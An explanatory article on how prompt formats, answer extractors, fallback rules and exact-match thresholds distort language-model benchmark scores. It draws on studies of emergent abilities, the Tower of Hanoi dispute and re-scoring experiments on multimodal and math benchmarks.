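# How prompt formats and scoring procedures distort AI evaluation results

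## How a model's answer becomes a score

A language model is a computer program that has learned from very large amounts of text how to continue or answer a piece of text. Researchers, companies and governments compare these models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, each with a reference answer or some other basis for marking. The published result is usually one number, such as 82% of questions answered correctly. Developers advertise these numbers, and customers use them to choose products.

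A script usually formats each question, sends it to the model, looks for an answer in the reply, compares that answer with the key and averages the results. The people who write the script make choices at every step, and some of those choices change the score even though the model is unchanged. An *evaluation artifact* is a feature of the results that comes from how someone tested or scored a model, not from the property under test. It may be an apparent capability, an apparent deficit or an apparent structure, which is a pattern such as a ranking, a personality trait or a sudden jump in performance that the results show but the model may not have.

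Agreed standards for this work are recent. In January 2026, a notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge". In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), which brings together nine countries and the European Union, published *Best Practice*, with advice for outside evaluators.

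### One question through the pipeline

Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, treat the whole chain as a *measurement pipeline* and write it as a nested function. The score S of a model m on a benchmark is

S = A(E(I(m, P(D))))

which unwinds from the inside out.

An item in the dataset, D, might ask which gas makes up most of Earth's atmosphere and offer the options (A) oxygen, (B) nitrogen, (C) argon and (D) carbon dioxide. The item also includes the correct answer, B, which the model does not see.

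P is the prompt specification, which turns the item into the text that the model receives. A prompt template is a form with blanks for the question and the options. Berriche and colleagues' template for single-answer questions opens with a request for the option letter and ends with the word "Answer:", so that a letter is the natural continuation. Other templates put a few solved examples first. The *prompt format* is everything in the prompt that could change without changing the task: separators, option labels, capital letters, and the requested form of the answer. For models trained for conversation, a chat template then adds special markers where the user's turn begins and ends, and each family of models has its own markers. An evaluator who runs a model on their own machines can easily get these wrong, and NAAIMES lists misconfigured chat templates among the faults that are hard to detect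 from aggregate results.

I stands for inference, the stage at which the model produces its reply. The model works on *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. A setting called temperature controls how random the pick is, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. The loop ends when the model produces an end marker, the reply reaches a token limit, or a *stop sequence* appears, which is a string the evaluator chose in advance, such as a line break. Limits and stop sequences save money, but they can cut a reply off before the answer. For example, if the stop sequence is a line break and the model writes a line of reasoning first, the reply ends before the model gives its answer letter.

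E is extraction and scoring. The *extractor* is the code or model that finds the final answer in the reply. Berriche and colleagues publish a simple extractor, which they used for comparisons but not for their main scores. It starts from the last line and searches for "Answer:" followed by a letter from A to D. If it finds none, it looks for a line that is just one of those letters, then a line that begins with one, then any of those letters standing alone.

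When an extractor finds no answer in a reply, a *fallback rule* determines the score. Hasan and Lwowski (2026), in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, found several such rules in the released code of eight benchmarks that pair questions with images. Some scorers take the option whose spelling is closest to the reply, some pick an option at random, one defaults to "yes", and one marks the reply wrong. The fallback rule matters more when the *non-compliance rate*, the share of replies that do not give an answer in the requested form, is higher.

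Aggregation combines the results for individual questions into one score, usually by averaging. MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, covers 57 subjects with different numbers of questions, so averaging over all questions can give a different score from averaging the 57 subject scores. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, who maintain a popular library of evaluation software, report in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) that this choice shifts results by several percentage points. The *denominator policy* determines whether unreadable replies count toward the total when computing accuracy. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, the extractor can read 60 replies, and 48 of those are right. The accuracy is 80% if unreadable replies are excluded and 48% if they are included.

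### Three ways to grade

Grading is difficult because people and models can express the same answer in many ways. Biderman and colleagues call this the Key Problem. An ideal grader would recognize when two differently worded replies mean the same thing, but the best automatic tools for doing so are the models being evaluated. Three grading methods are common, and each avoids the problem but has drawbacks.

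The most familiar scoring method is to match text extracted from the model's reply against the answer key. It takes little compute and always gives identical replies the same mark, but it works only if the reply is in a form the extractor can handle. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a reply in any other form is usually marked wrong.

*Likelihood scoring* avoids reading a reply altogether. The evaluator supplies the options, computes how probable the model makes each one as a continuation of the prompt, and takes the most probable option as the answer. If x is the prompt and an option y consists of the tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, then

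log P(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + …

An evaluator can score an answer option by multiplying the probabilities of its successive tokens, or by adding their logarithms. The options can be single letters or whole answer texts. When they are whole texts, longer options tend to lose because each extra token multiplies the probability by another number below one.

In an invented example for the atmosphere question, "nitrogen" is one token with probability 0.20, and "carbon dioxide" is two tokens with probabilities 0.15 and 0.95. The product for carbon dioxide is about 0.14, so nitrogen scores higher and the model gets the question right. A common correction divides each answer's log-probability by its number of tokens. This gives nitrogen −1.61 and carbon dioxide −0.97, so the model gets the question wrong. Biderman and colleagues describe two other corrections, one that divides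 by length in bytes and one that compares each option's probability with and without the question. Evaluators do not always report which of these they applied.

According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, likelihood scoring is more common for models that have had only their initial training and have not yet learned to follow a question-and-answer format, while matching generated text is standard for finished assistants. The choice also depends on computation and access. *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) puts likelihood scoring at one run of the model per option and a generated reply at one run per token. But Biderman and colleagues note that many companies that sell access to their models do not reveal the token probabilities. Outside evaluators of those models therefore have to work from the generated text.

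The remaining method is a *model judge*, a language model that decides whether a reply is correct or which of two replies is better. Berriche and colleagues tell their judge to copy the reply's final answer, ignoring letters mentioned in passing, and then mark it correct or incorrect. They forbid it to infer or repair an answer. A judge can recognize "nitrogen" as option B even when the reply doesn't give the letter. It can also make mistakes, so NAAIMES advises evaluators to check any judge against human markers on a representative sample.

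### What an artifact does to the results

Suppose a model answers the atmosphere question with "Nitrogen is a gas that makes up most of the air." Any reader would mark this correct. The simple extractor described above finds no "Answer:", no line containing only a single letter and no line that starts with A, B, C or D. Its final step is to look for a letter standing alone, in upper or lower case, and it finds the article "a". It returns option A, oxygen, so the model loses the point.

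The same sentence can also be wrongly marked correct. Suppose the question is which gas a burning candle consumes, with the same four options, and the answer key is now A. The sentence about nitrogen is at best irrelevant, but the extractor again returns A, which now matches the key.

If the extractor took A from every reply this model gave, and A were the correct answer to a quarter of the questions, the model would score 25%, the same as blind guessing, even if every sentence it wrote were true. It would also seem to have a *response bias*, a tendency to choose a certain label or position whatever the question. A second model with the same knowledge that replied only with letters would score 100%. If the two were successive versions from one developer, the higher score would look like a large gain in knowledge, even though only the style of reply had changed.

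The same reply can be scored differently depending on the method. Hasan and Lwowski describe a model that was asked whether an industrial part was defective and replied "The object is a nail." The benchmark's scorer chose "Yes" as the option closest in spelling and marked the reply correct, while a human reader recorded that the model had given no answer. A scorer that rejects replies it can't match to an option would have marked it wrong, and likelihood scoring would have used whichever option the model gave the higher probability.

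Random sampling error arises because a model may answer the same question differently on another run, and another set of questions would have given a somewhat different average. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice on statistical methods, distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, performance on the questions in the test, from *generalized accuracy*, performance on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error for generalized accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of questions. At 80% accuracy, it is four percentage points with 100 questions and 0.4 with 10,000. Adding questions does not reduce the error caused by the article "a" and only makes the evaluator more confident of the 25%.

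Wrong answer keys also need separate treatment. If the key for the atmosphere question listed oxygen, a model that answered B in the required format would lose the point under every prompt and every extractor, and the remedy would be to check the key against the chemistry. Berriche and colleagues count such errors as pipeline failures at stage D, which is reasonable for an audit. Separating them from format and scoring errors helps when tracing causes, because an experiment that varies only the format or the scorer cannot reveal a wrong key.

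Contamination, or training on the test, happens even earlier. The pipeline may work perfectly and still record a correct answer that the model has memorized. The usual protection is to keep questions or answers private, and a NIST program covered in PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* tests models on data they could not have been trained on. When a model has learned the layout of a test, its higher score is partly contamination and partly artifact. NAAIMES warns that training on a benchmark's format alone can raise scores, and Biderman and colleagues observed developers tuning their models to the separators that one public leaderboard used.

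### Reliability, validity and the construct

Truong and Koyejo (2025), in *AI Measurement Science*, treat *reliability* as a matter of signal against noise and *validity* as whether an evaluation measures what it is meant to measure. The extractor that mistakes the article "a" for the answer A is reliable, because it returns A every time it runs on the same sentence, but it isn't valid, because its output doesn't measure what the model knows about gases.

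Reliability also depends on what one allows to vary. The 25% is stable over repeated scoring but no longer holds once someone substitutes a better extractor. Berriche and colleagues study reliability in this wider sense, as stability under different reasonable pipelines. They add that a benchmark could pass such a test and still fail to measure the real-world ability it names. Comparing groups, such as people and models, also requires *measurement invariance*, which means that the test relates to the property in the same way in each group.

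The property that a test is meant to measure is its *construct*, and what counts as an artifact depends on it. Suppose a shop wants a model to turn customers' emails into orders in JSON, a structured text format that programs can process. A reply that lists the right products but omits a bracket would stop the next program, so it should be marked wrong. A lenient judge that overlooked the missing bracket would credit the model with an ability it hasn't shown. But if a chemistry test asks for JSON only to make marking easier, a missing bracket is not evidence about the model's knowledge of chemistry, and marking the answer wrong because of it would produce an artifact.

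Berriche and colleagues checked whether any of the eight benchmarks in their audit set out to test compliance with an output format. None did, so they let their judge accept correct answers in any form. If format compliance and correctness both matter, it is sensible to report them separately, as NAAIMES recommends for any construct with several components. One score would show how often the JSON was valid, and the other how often the order was right.

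### Re-scoring and re-generation

To find out whether a step in the pipeline has distorted a score, one changes that step and looks at what happens. How much the result proves depends on where the step lies. Write R for the replies that a model has already produced, so that R = I(m, P(D)). In *re-scoring*, the researcher keeps R on file and applies two versions of the later steps to it. With two extractors or grading rules, E₁ and E₂, the difference in score is

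A(E₁(R)) − A(E₂(R))

The two terms differ only in E, so the whole difference is the effect of E, and no statistical argument is needed to show this. Hasan and Lwowski based their study on this property. They stored one set of replies from each model and applied different rules to the same text.

The result is exact only for those replies from those models, and only if the scorer always treats the same text the same way. A model judge may not, so two passes over identical replies can differ by chance. The result also gives only the size of an effect, and somebody has to read the replies to determine which rule was right.

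A change to the prompt or to the generation settings calls for *re-generation*: the model has to answer again, and the comparison becomes

A(E(R₁)) − A(E(R₂))

with two different sets of replies. Say that a new template raises a score by ten percentage points. The model may now be choosing better options. It may be choosing the same options as before and writing them in a form that the extractor can find. Some replies would have changed on a second run anyway, since outputs vary even at temperature zero, for instance because of the way a provider processes requests in batches, as NAAIMES notes. Berriche and colleagues add that a company can alter a hosted model without changing its name. Repeating each condition several times gives an estimate of the run-to-run variation. It does not separate better choices from more readable ones, and for that the researcher has to go back to both sets of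 replies and score each with a second extractor or a human reader.

Berriche and colleagues put comparisons between likelihood scoring and generated answers in a separate class, *paired evaluation*, in which the same model is tested on the same questions with both methods. Because likelihood scoring uses no generated reply, there is no common text to hold fixed. A gap between the two scores shows that the choice of method matters for that model, but not which method came closer to measuring what the model can do.

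## What thresholds, guessing and missing answers do to a score

An evaluator can calculate the size of some scoring artifacts before running any model. These artifacts come from rules that give credit only for a perfect answer, and from rules for replies in which the extractor finds no answer.

### All-or-nothing marking

Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and the scorer gives a point only if the whole reply matches. Suppose also that the model gets each token right with probability p and that errors are independent, so an error on one token doesn't change the chance of an error on another. The probability of a perfect answer is then p^10, or p^L for an answer of L tokens.

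| Chance that each token is right | Chance of a perfect ten-token answer | Average wrong tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.11 | 2.0 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 | 1.0 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.1 |

Accuracy on single tokens rises by 19 percentage points from the top row to the bottom, while the exact-match score rises by about 80. An evaluator who looked only at exact matches might conclude that the model had suddenly learned the task, even though counting wrong tokens would show steady improvement.

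Exact-match scoring can hide progress in weak models. A model that gets each token right half the time produces a perfect ten-token answer about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 such questions, it scores zero about nine times out of ten, the same score as a model that has no ability at the task.

Multiple-choice questions have a threshold too. Under likelihood scoring, if a model gives the right option a probability of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.33, and its successor gives them 0.34 and 0.32, the score on that question goes from zero to one. The benchmark average jumps if many questions cross the threshold at about the same model size. If they cross at widely different sizes, the average rises gradually, even though each question's score changes all at once.

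### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller ones would not predict it. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps in ability came from the choice of metric.

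*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), a survey of the debate, includes a typical case. On three-digit addition, a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 1%, one with 13 billion scored 8%, and one with 175 billion scored 80%. If an answer has three digits and errors are independent, the cube roots of these scores give per-digit accuracies of about 22%, 43% and 93%. The largest model is more than thirteen times the size of the second. For each doubling in size, per-digit accuracy rises by about 19 percentage points over the first step and 13 over the second, so it does not improve faster at the larger step, despite the apparent leap in the scores.

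Schaeffer and colleagues made the argument general. Researchers had already found that a model's average loss falls smoothly as models grow. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If the loss falls as a power of the number of parameters N, then for some constants c > 0 and α < 0

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

and the exact-match score is p(N)^L. Every part of this formula is smooth. But on the usual chart, with model size on a logarithmic axis, the curve for a long answer stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

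They tested the idea by grading the same GPT-3 family outputs on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition in two ways. Under exact match, performance jumped as model size increased when the answer had four or five digits. Under token edit distance, which counts the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the reply into the answer, performance improved gradually. They also generated more test questions, which gave exact match enough resolution to show that even the small models scored above chance. To show that a metric can create a jump where nobody had reported one, they trained networks to compress and rebuild images, and counted an image as rebuilt only if its error fell below a cutoff. As network size increased, the average error fell smoothly, but the number of images counted as rebuilt rose sharply.

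Their survey of BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on its tasks appeared under two metrics, exact match and multiple-choice grading. That share is harder to interpret than the re-scoring because it depends partly on how many of the tasks use those metrics.

Some of the replies concern the substitute metric, edit distance. Berti and colleagues point out that 4237 + 5487 is 9724, and that a model answering 2724 is only one token away from the right answer but off by 7,000 in value. They also object that the chart of exact-match scores with more test questions has a logarithmic vertical axis, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look gentle. The first objection is about what the score is meant to measure. Someone who needs correct sums should use exact match, and a jump in that score then reflects a jump in the model's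 usefulness. Edit distance should also be considered when the aim is to forecast how the next model will perform.

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for thresholds that remain when the metric changes. They trained models of up to 32 billion parameters from scratch and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve benchmarks, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, the Chinese examination benchmark C-Eval, and a set of school mathematics problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the training loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. Models of different sizes passed the threshold at the same loss.

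For the two examination benchmarks, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with two continuous measures, the probability the model gave to the correct option and the *Brier score*. The Brier score compares each option's probability with 1 if the option is correct and 0 if it is wrong, then adds up the squared differences, so lower is better. It fell before the loss reached the threshold, but a fall from 1.5 to 0.75 may show only that the model has stopped being overconfident. A model that always puts everything on option A gets 1.5, and one that gives each of four options 25% without reading the question gets 0.75, though both are right a quarter of the time. The score did not improve past 0.75 until the loss reached the threshold.

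This is good evidence that a discontinuous metric did not produce the flat stretch. It is weaker evidence of a sudden change, because performance rises gradually after the threshold rather than jumping. A continuous metric also does not remove the effect of the format. A model that has not yet learned to answer with an option letter will spread its probability over the letters in a way that does not reflect what it knows about the subject.

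That possibility matters for the experiments in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, where Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of the same model that differed only in the random seed. The seed sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. In one experiment, they trained 200 small models of each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies split into a group that succeeded and a group that failed. As the size grew, the share of successes rose gradually, but the most common result jumped. A researcher who trained one model per size, as is usual, could find a sudden leap or a smooth rise depending on the seeds.

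To check for a threshold effect, Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous error score, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, averaged over the test. The two groups remained. They then reset the top layers of a language model with about 0.5 billion parameters and retrained 80 copies on news text, with MMLU-style questions making up 10% of the data. Some copies scored at or above 25% on MMLU and others near 0%, and the split again persisted in a continuous measure. But a score near 0% on four-option questions is far worse than blind guessing, and Zhao and colleagues attribute it to copies failing to answer in the multiple-choice format. So the two groups did differ, but mostly in how they handled the format rather than in knowledge.

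The argument from p^L shows that smooth improvement in the parts can produce a sharp rise in the score, so the rise alone is no evidence of a sudden change in the model. It doesn't show that a particular sharp rise came about this way. Schaeffer and colleagues write that the independence assumption is false, though useful as an approximation, and that language models may still have emergent abilities. A smooth average doesn't show that learning was smooth either, because a model that learns many separate skills abruptly at different times can have a total loss that falls smoothly, as Zhilin Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory.

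The same caution applies to a study by Sun and Wang that Berti and colleagues describe. It covered more than 5,000 models from a public leaderboard and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. The models came from many families with different training data, and if each family jumped at a different size, pooling them would smooth the jumps away. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) conclude that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all, and the evidence supports this. The easiest way to check any single claim of emergence is to re-score the stored outputs with partial credit.

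### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The arithmetic of perfect answers also bears on a dispute that began in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, on puzzles of adjustable size. In one puzzle, the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. The researchers took 25 samples from each model at each size, allowed up to 64,000 tokens, and checked every move with a simulator. Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles but none beyond a certain size. The researchers interpreted this collapse as a limit on the models' ability to reason.

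An illegal move fails the whole attempt, so the chance of success is p^L, where L now counts moves instead of tokens. Ten disks need 1,023 moves, and a model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would complete them all 36% of the time. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves and therefore roughly squares the chance of success. With the same accuracy per move, the model would succeed 88% of the time with seven disks, 60% with nine, 13% with eleven and 2% with twelve. A chart of success against the number of disks would show a collapse, even though the model's accuracy per move hadn't changed.

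*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply published within days, included a version of this calculation. If a model gets each token right 99.99% of the time, its chance of getting a 10,000-token answer entirely right is less than 37%.

However, independent errors at a constant rate do not fit the data well. If slips were the whole explanation, the models would write longer answers as the puzzles grew and make a mistake somewhere along the way. Shojaee and colleagues found that near the collapse the models wrote less working as the puzzles grew, although they were far below the token limit, so they were evidently doing something different on the large puzzles. The rate of slips would also have to be fairly high. If p is 0.999, the chance of 25 failures out of 25 at ten disks is about one in 70,000. If p is 0.997, the chance is about 30%, so a model that gets 99.7%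 of moves right could plausibly score zero at ten disks. But the same model would solve about 46% of eight-disk puzzles, and Lawsen puts the collapse before nine disks for most models. A proper test of the independence assumption would check whether adding one disk roughly squares the success rate.

Lawsen attributed the collapse to models reaching the limit on their output length, or expecting to. The calculation in the first version of the reply assumed that a model had to repeat the list of moves throughout its working, which would use up 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the collapse occurred. Readers pointed out that the models do not do this. A single list for twelve disks fits within the limit, since it takes about 41,000 tokens at roughly ten per move. The corrected reply says that the collapse comes well before the limit and suggests that models choose to stop early.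 Its evidence is an output from someone else's replication, in which a model wrote that it would stop to avoid making the answer too long. This shows that some failures are abbreviations, but not how many.

Lawsen also asked several models for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and reports very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, though with too few trials for firm statistics. Writing the well-known recursive procedure shows that a model knows the method, while listing a thousand legal moves shows that it can carry the method out without losing its place. If a model can do the first but not the second, it is wrong to say either that it cannot solve the puzzle or that nothing has gone wrong.

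The most damaging objection concerns another puzzle, River Crossing, in which pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat under restrictions on who may be left with whom. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for the larger groups, but Lawsen cites a proof that six or more pairs cannot all cross in a boat that size. Every model was bound to score zero on those puzzles, so these zeros don't measure reasoning. The objection doesn't apply to the Tower of Hanoi results, because that puzzle always has a solution.

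### Replies with no readable answer

Shojaee and colleagues analysed only samples that followed the requested format, which excluded all other samples from the denominator. The effect of this choice can also be calculated. Let q be the share of replies in which the extractor finds an answer, a the accuracy among those replies, and k the number of options per question. Suppose model A gives a readable answer to 70% of four-option questions and gets 80% of those right, while model B always gives a readable answer and gets 60% right.

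| What the scorer does with unreadable replies | Formula | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | a | 80% | 60% |
| Marks them wrong | qa | 56% | 60% |
| Picks an option at random | qa + (1 − q)/k | 63.5% | 60% |

Model A leads under the first and third rules but trails under the second, although both models' replies are the same in all three cases. The gap between a model's scores under the first two rules grows as q shrinks. If a model gives two readable replies in a thousand and both are right, it scores 100% under one of these rules and 0.2% under the other.

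Each rule amounts to a guess about the replies that the extractor could not read. Suppose a human reader went through them and found the right answer in a share b. The accuracy over all the questions would then be

qa + (1 − q)b

Leaving out unreadable replies gives the correct score only if b equals a, meaning that the model's unreadable replies are correct as often as its readable ones. This fails if, for example, hard questions lead to long working that hits the token limit. Marking unreadable replies wrong assumes that b is zero, and picking an answer at random assumes that b is 1/k.

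Without reading the replies, we know only that b lies between 0 and 1, so model A's accuracy is somewhere between 56% and 86%. The width of that range is the non-compliance rate. Model A is more accurate than model B if more than about 13% of model A's unreadable replies contain the right answer. A person could check this by reading a sample of them.

The random rule also adds noise. With 1,000 questions and 300 unreadable replies, the random picks give the score a standard deviation of 0.75 percentage points, so two passes over the same stored text can easily differ by a point. An evaluator can avoid this by adding the expected value, (1 − q)/k, instead of picking at random. Another drawback is that the rule makes format failures look like a lack of knowledge. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the retrained copies that scored near 0% on MMLU would have scored about 25% under a random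 fallback, the same as models that answered in the right format but knew none of the answers.

A scorer can also replace every unreadable reply with a fixed default answer. One scorer that Hasan and Lwowski examined uses "yes", so unreadable replies earn credit whenever "yes" is correct. On a test where "yes" is correct for 60% of the questions, a model that never gives a readable answer scores 60%.

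### The correction for guessing

Readable answers can be guesses too. The classical correction assumes that a test-taker knows the answer to a share c of the questions and guesses blindly among the k options on the rest. The expected score s is then c + (1 − c)/k, and solving for c gives

c = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

On a four-option test, a score of 60% corresponds to answering 47% of the questions correctly without guessing, compared with only 20% on a yes/no test. Correcting for guessing doesn't change the ranking on a given test when every model answers every question, because it rescales all the scores in the same way. It is mainly useful for comparing tests with different numbers of options.

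When some answers are missing, examiners correct for guessing by dividing the number of wrong answers by k − 1, where k is the number of options, and subtracting the result from the number of right answers. A blank counts as zero. Out of 100 four-option questions, model A has 56 right, 14 wrong and 30 blank, which gives 51.3. Model B has 60 right and 40 wrong, which gives 46.7. The random fallback, which replaces each missing answer with a random choice, always produces the same ranking in its expected scores, because both methods give a missing answer the same value as a blind guess.

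The formula's weak point is its assumption that a test-taker either knows the answer or has no idea. Someone who can rule out two of the four options will guess right half the time, and the formula counts a third of those guesses as knowledge. If a tempting wrong option misleads test-takers, they will do worse than chance and the formula will subtract too much.

A language model that doesn't know an answer may always choose the same letter. The correction still gives such a model a score of zero if the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions. But if A is correct for 40% of the questions, a model that always picks A scores 40% before the correction and 20% after it, as if it knew a fifth of the answers.

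## Scoring the same outputs under different rules

The arithmetic of fallback rules gives the range within which a score can move, and researchers have re-scored real replies to measure how far scores do move. Hasan and Lwowski ran their eight benchmarks on five models whose weights anyone can download, each small enough for a single 16-gigabyte graphics card. They set the temperature to zero and scored the replies with each benchmark's published code. Then they re-scored the same replies, changing only the fallback rule.

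### Five rules for one reply

The earlier reply "The object is a nail" answered a question in MMAD, an industrial inspection benchmark. The options were "Yes" and "No", and the answer key lists "Yes" as correct.

MMAD's scorer uses a *closest-option snap*, which picks the answer option most similar to the reply. A standard Python function measures similarity by doubling the number of characters that two strings share in the same order and dividing by their combined length. The reply contains the "e" and "s" of "Yes" but only the "o" of "No", because it has no capital N. "Yes" scores about 0.17 and "No" about 0.09, so the reply earns a point. The function normally rejects any match below 0.6, but MMAD's code sets this cutoff to zero, so any text becomes an answer. Two medical benchmarks, OmniMedVQA and PMC-VQA, use similar snaps.

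The same reply would earn the point half the time under a *random fallback*, the rule used by MMMU, which has college-level questions, and ScienceQA, which has school science questions. POPE, which asks whether an object appears in a picture, uses a *default class*. Its scorer treats any unreadable reply as "yes", which is the correct answer here, so the reply would earn the point. The mathematics benchmark MathVision uses *abstention*, which gives no point. Likelihood scoring might or might not give the point.

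### The gap on MMAD

MMAD prompts the model to answer directly with the option's letter. Three of the five models always did. The other two often described the picture instead, and Pixtral once replied, "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." The accuracies below all come from the same 1,670 stored replies per model.

| Model | Unreadable replies | Accuracy if marked wrong | Accuracy with the snap | Gap in percentage points |
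|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 44.4% | 65.6% | 21.2 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 52.2% | 74.1% | 22.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen3-VL-8B | 0% | same | same | 0 |

The 16-token reply limit may have cut some answers off, but raising it to 64 narrowed the gaps only to about 18 and 17 points.

To check which column is more accurate, Hasan and Lwowski had people read 110 of the unreadable replies, mixed with 20 readable ones as a control. The readers saw the question, the options and the reply, but not the answer key or any scorer's verdict, and recorded which option the model had committed to, if any. One reader was an author of the study and the other did not know its hypothesis. They agreed on 38 of the 40 replies that both read, a Cohen's kappa of 0.91 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A model judge, Claude Opus 4.8, matched the human label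 on 127 of the 130 replies.

The models had committed to an option in only 23% of the 110 unreadable replies. In 17%, the model had given the right answer in words, for example by writing "No." without a letter. The snap marked 72% correct, so at least 55% of the replies earned a point for an answer the model had not given. Abstention marked every reply wrong, which was also inaccurate, but its 0% was much closer to 17% than the snap's 72% was.

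The largest gap was on a yes/no task, partly because a random guess is right more often with two options than with four. Gemma's replies to MMMU were unreadable about as often as Pixtral's replies to MMAD (27% against 29%), but the fallback added only 4 points for Gemma in the run that Hasan and Lwowski scored, against 21 for Pixtral. Random guessing would be expected to add about 7 points for Gemma with four options, a quarter of 27%, and about 14.5 for Pixtral with two. The rest of Pixtral's gain arises because the snap turns most descriptions into "Yes", which is also the more common correct answer on MMAD. The number of options and the direction of the rule therefore each account for about half the difference between the two gains.

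MathVision had the highest share of unreadable replies, between 54% and 69% depending on the model. Its fallback never gives credit for an unreadable reply, even one that contains the right answer, so it added nothing to any score.

Hasan and Lwowski tested no proprietary models and none much larger than 12 billion parameters. The fallback has no effect on a model that always answers in the requested form, so the 22 points are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. But a scorer can also misread a reply even when it finds an answer there.

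### When the scorer finds the wrong answer

MMAD comes with thirteen scoring scripts. When a reply contains several option letters, eleven of the scripts keep the last one and two keep the first. This makes no difference to the scores of models that reply with one letter. Hasan and Lwowski also tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, a reasoning model that repeats the list of options in its working before it answers. Its non-compliance rate was zero, so no fallback applied. Keeping the last letter gave a score of 78.4% and matched the model's stated answer in every case the researchers could check. Keeping the first gave 68.9%, because that letter often came from the options the model had repeated.

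ScienceQA's extractor accepts only the wording "The answer is X." with a bare letter, but the models tended to write "The answer is (X)." instead. The extractor failed to match 507 of Llama's replies, 460 of which contained the parenthesized form. Accepting both forms, and marking any remaining unreadable replies as wrong, raised Llama's score from 44.8% to 74.3% on the same outputs.

PMC-VQA shows that a snap can also lower a score. Its scorer compares every reply with the text of the options, even after finding a letter, and may replace that letter with the result. For Llama, the snap added 2 points on unreadable replies and removed 21 by changing the answers from readable ones. On 153 of 600 questions, it replaced a correct letter that the scorer had already found.

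The effect on rankings is less clear. Hasan and Lwowski found no reliable change in the order of the five models when they changed only the fallback, but repairing the ScienceQA extractor moved Llama from last place to fourth. The fallback is probably acceptable for identifying the best of these models, but it is not acceptable for estimating how often a model will miss a defective part.

### Extractors for longer replies

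The same problem arises with text alone. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) had Qwen3-8B answer the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a set of school math problems, with a limit of 512 tokens per reply. Verma then ran three answer extractors on the same replies.

| What the extractor takes as the answer | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The last number in the reply | 1,192 | 90.37% |
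| The number after a marker of four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| A number after "answer is", "final answer" or an equals sign, otherwise the last number | 720 | 54.59% |

The third extractor did worst, although it looks the most permissive. Worked solutions contain many equals signs, so it often stopped at an intermediate step. For example, such a rule can return 9 if a reply contains "16 − 7 = 9" before the final answer of 18. The second extractor missed answers that the model did not put at the marker.

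Verma did not check the replies by hand, so the experiment shows only that the extractors' scores differ by up to 36 points. But the highest of the three scores is probably the most accurate, because a GSM8K answer can be any number and an extractor will seldom pick the right one by accident. The same inference would be wrong for a yes/no test like MMAD.

Re-scored results also depend on how the replies were generated, because an extractor cannot recover an answer if the model reached its token limit before writing it. In a separate run by Verma with the same model and the same 512-token limit, 3% of the replies reached the limit. With a limit of 256 tokens, 59% did, and accuracy was 51.55%.

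*Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (Jo, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared five methods of extracting answers from the replies of five open reasoning models. Four of the methods differ only in the pattern they search for. The fifth adds an instruction about the answer's format to the prompt, so it generates new replies instead of rescoring the same ones. These are some of the GSM8K results for the other four methods.

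| Extractor | Qwen3-32B | DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Strict pattern from a standard evaluation library | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Flexible pattern from the same library | 33.3% | 85.1% |
| Wider set of phrases such as "the answer is" | 89.6% | 83.4% |

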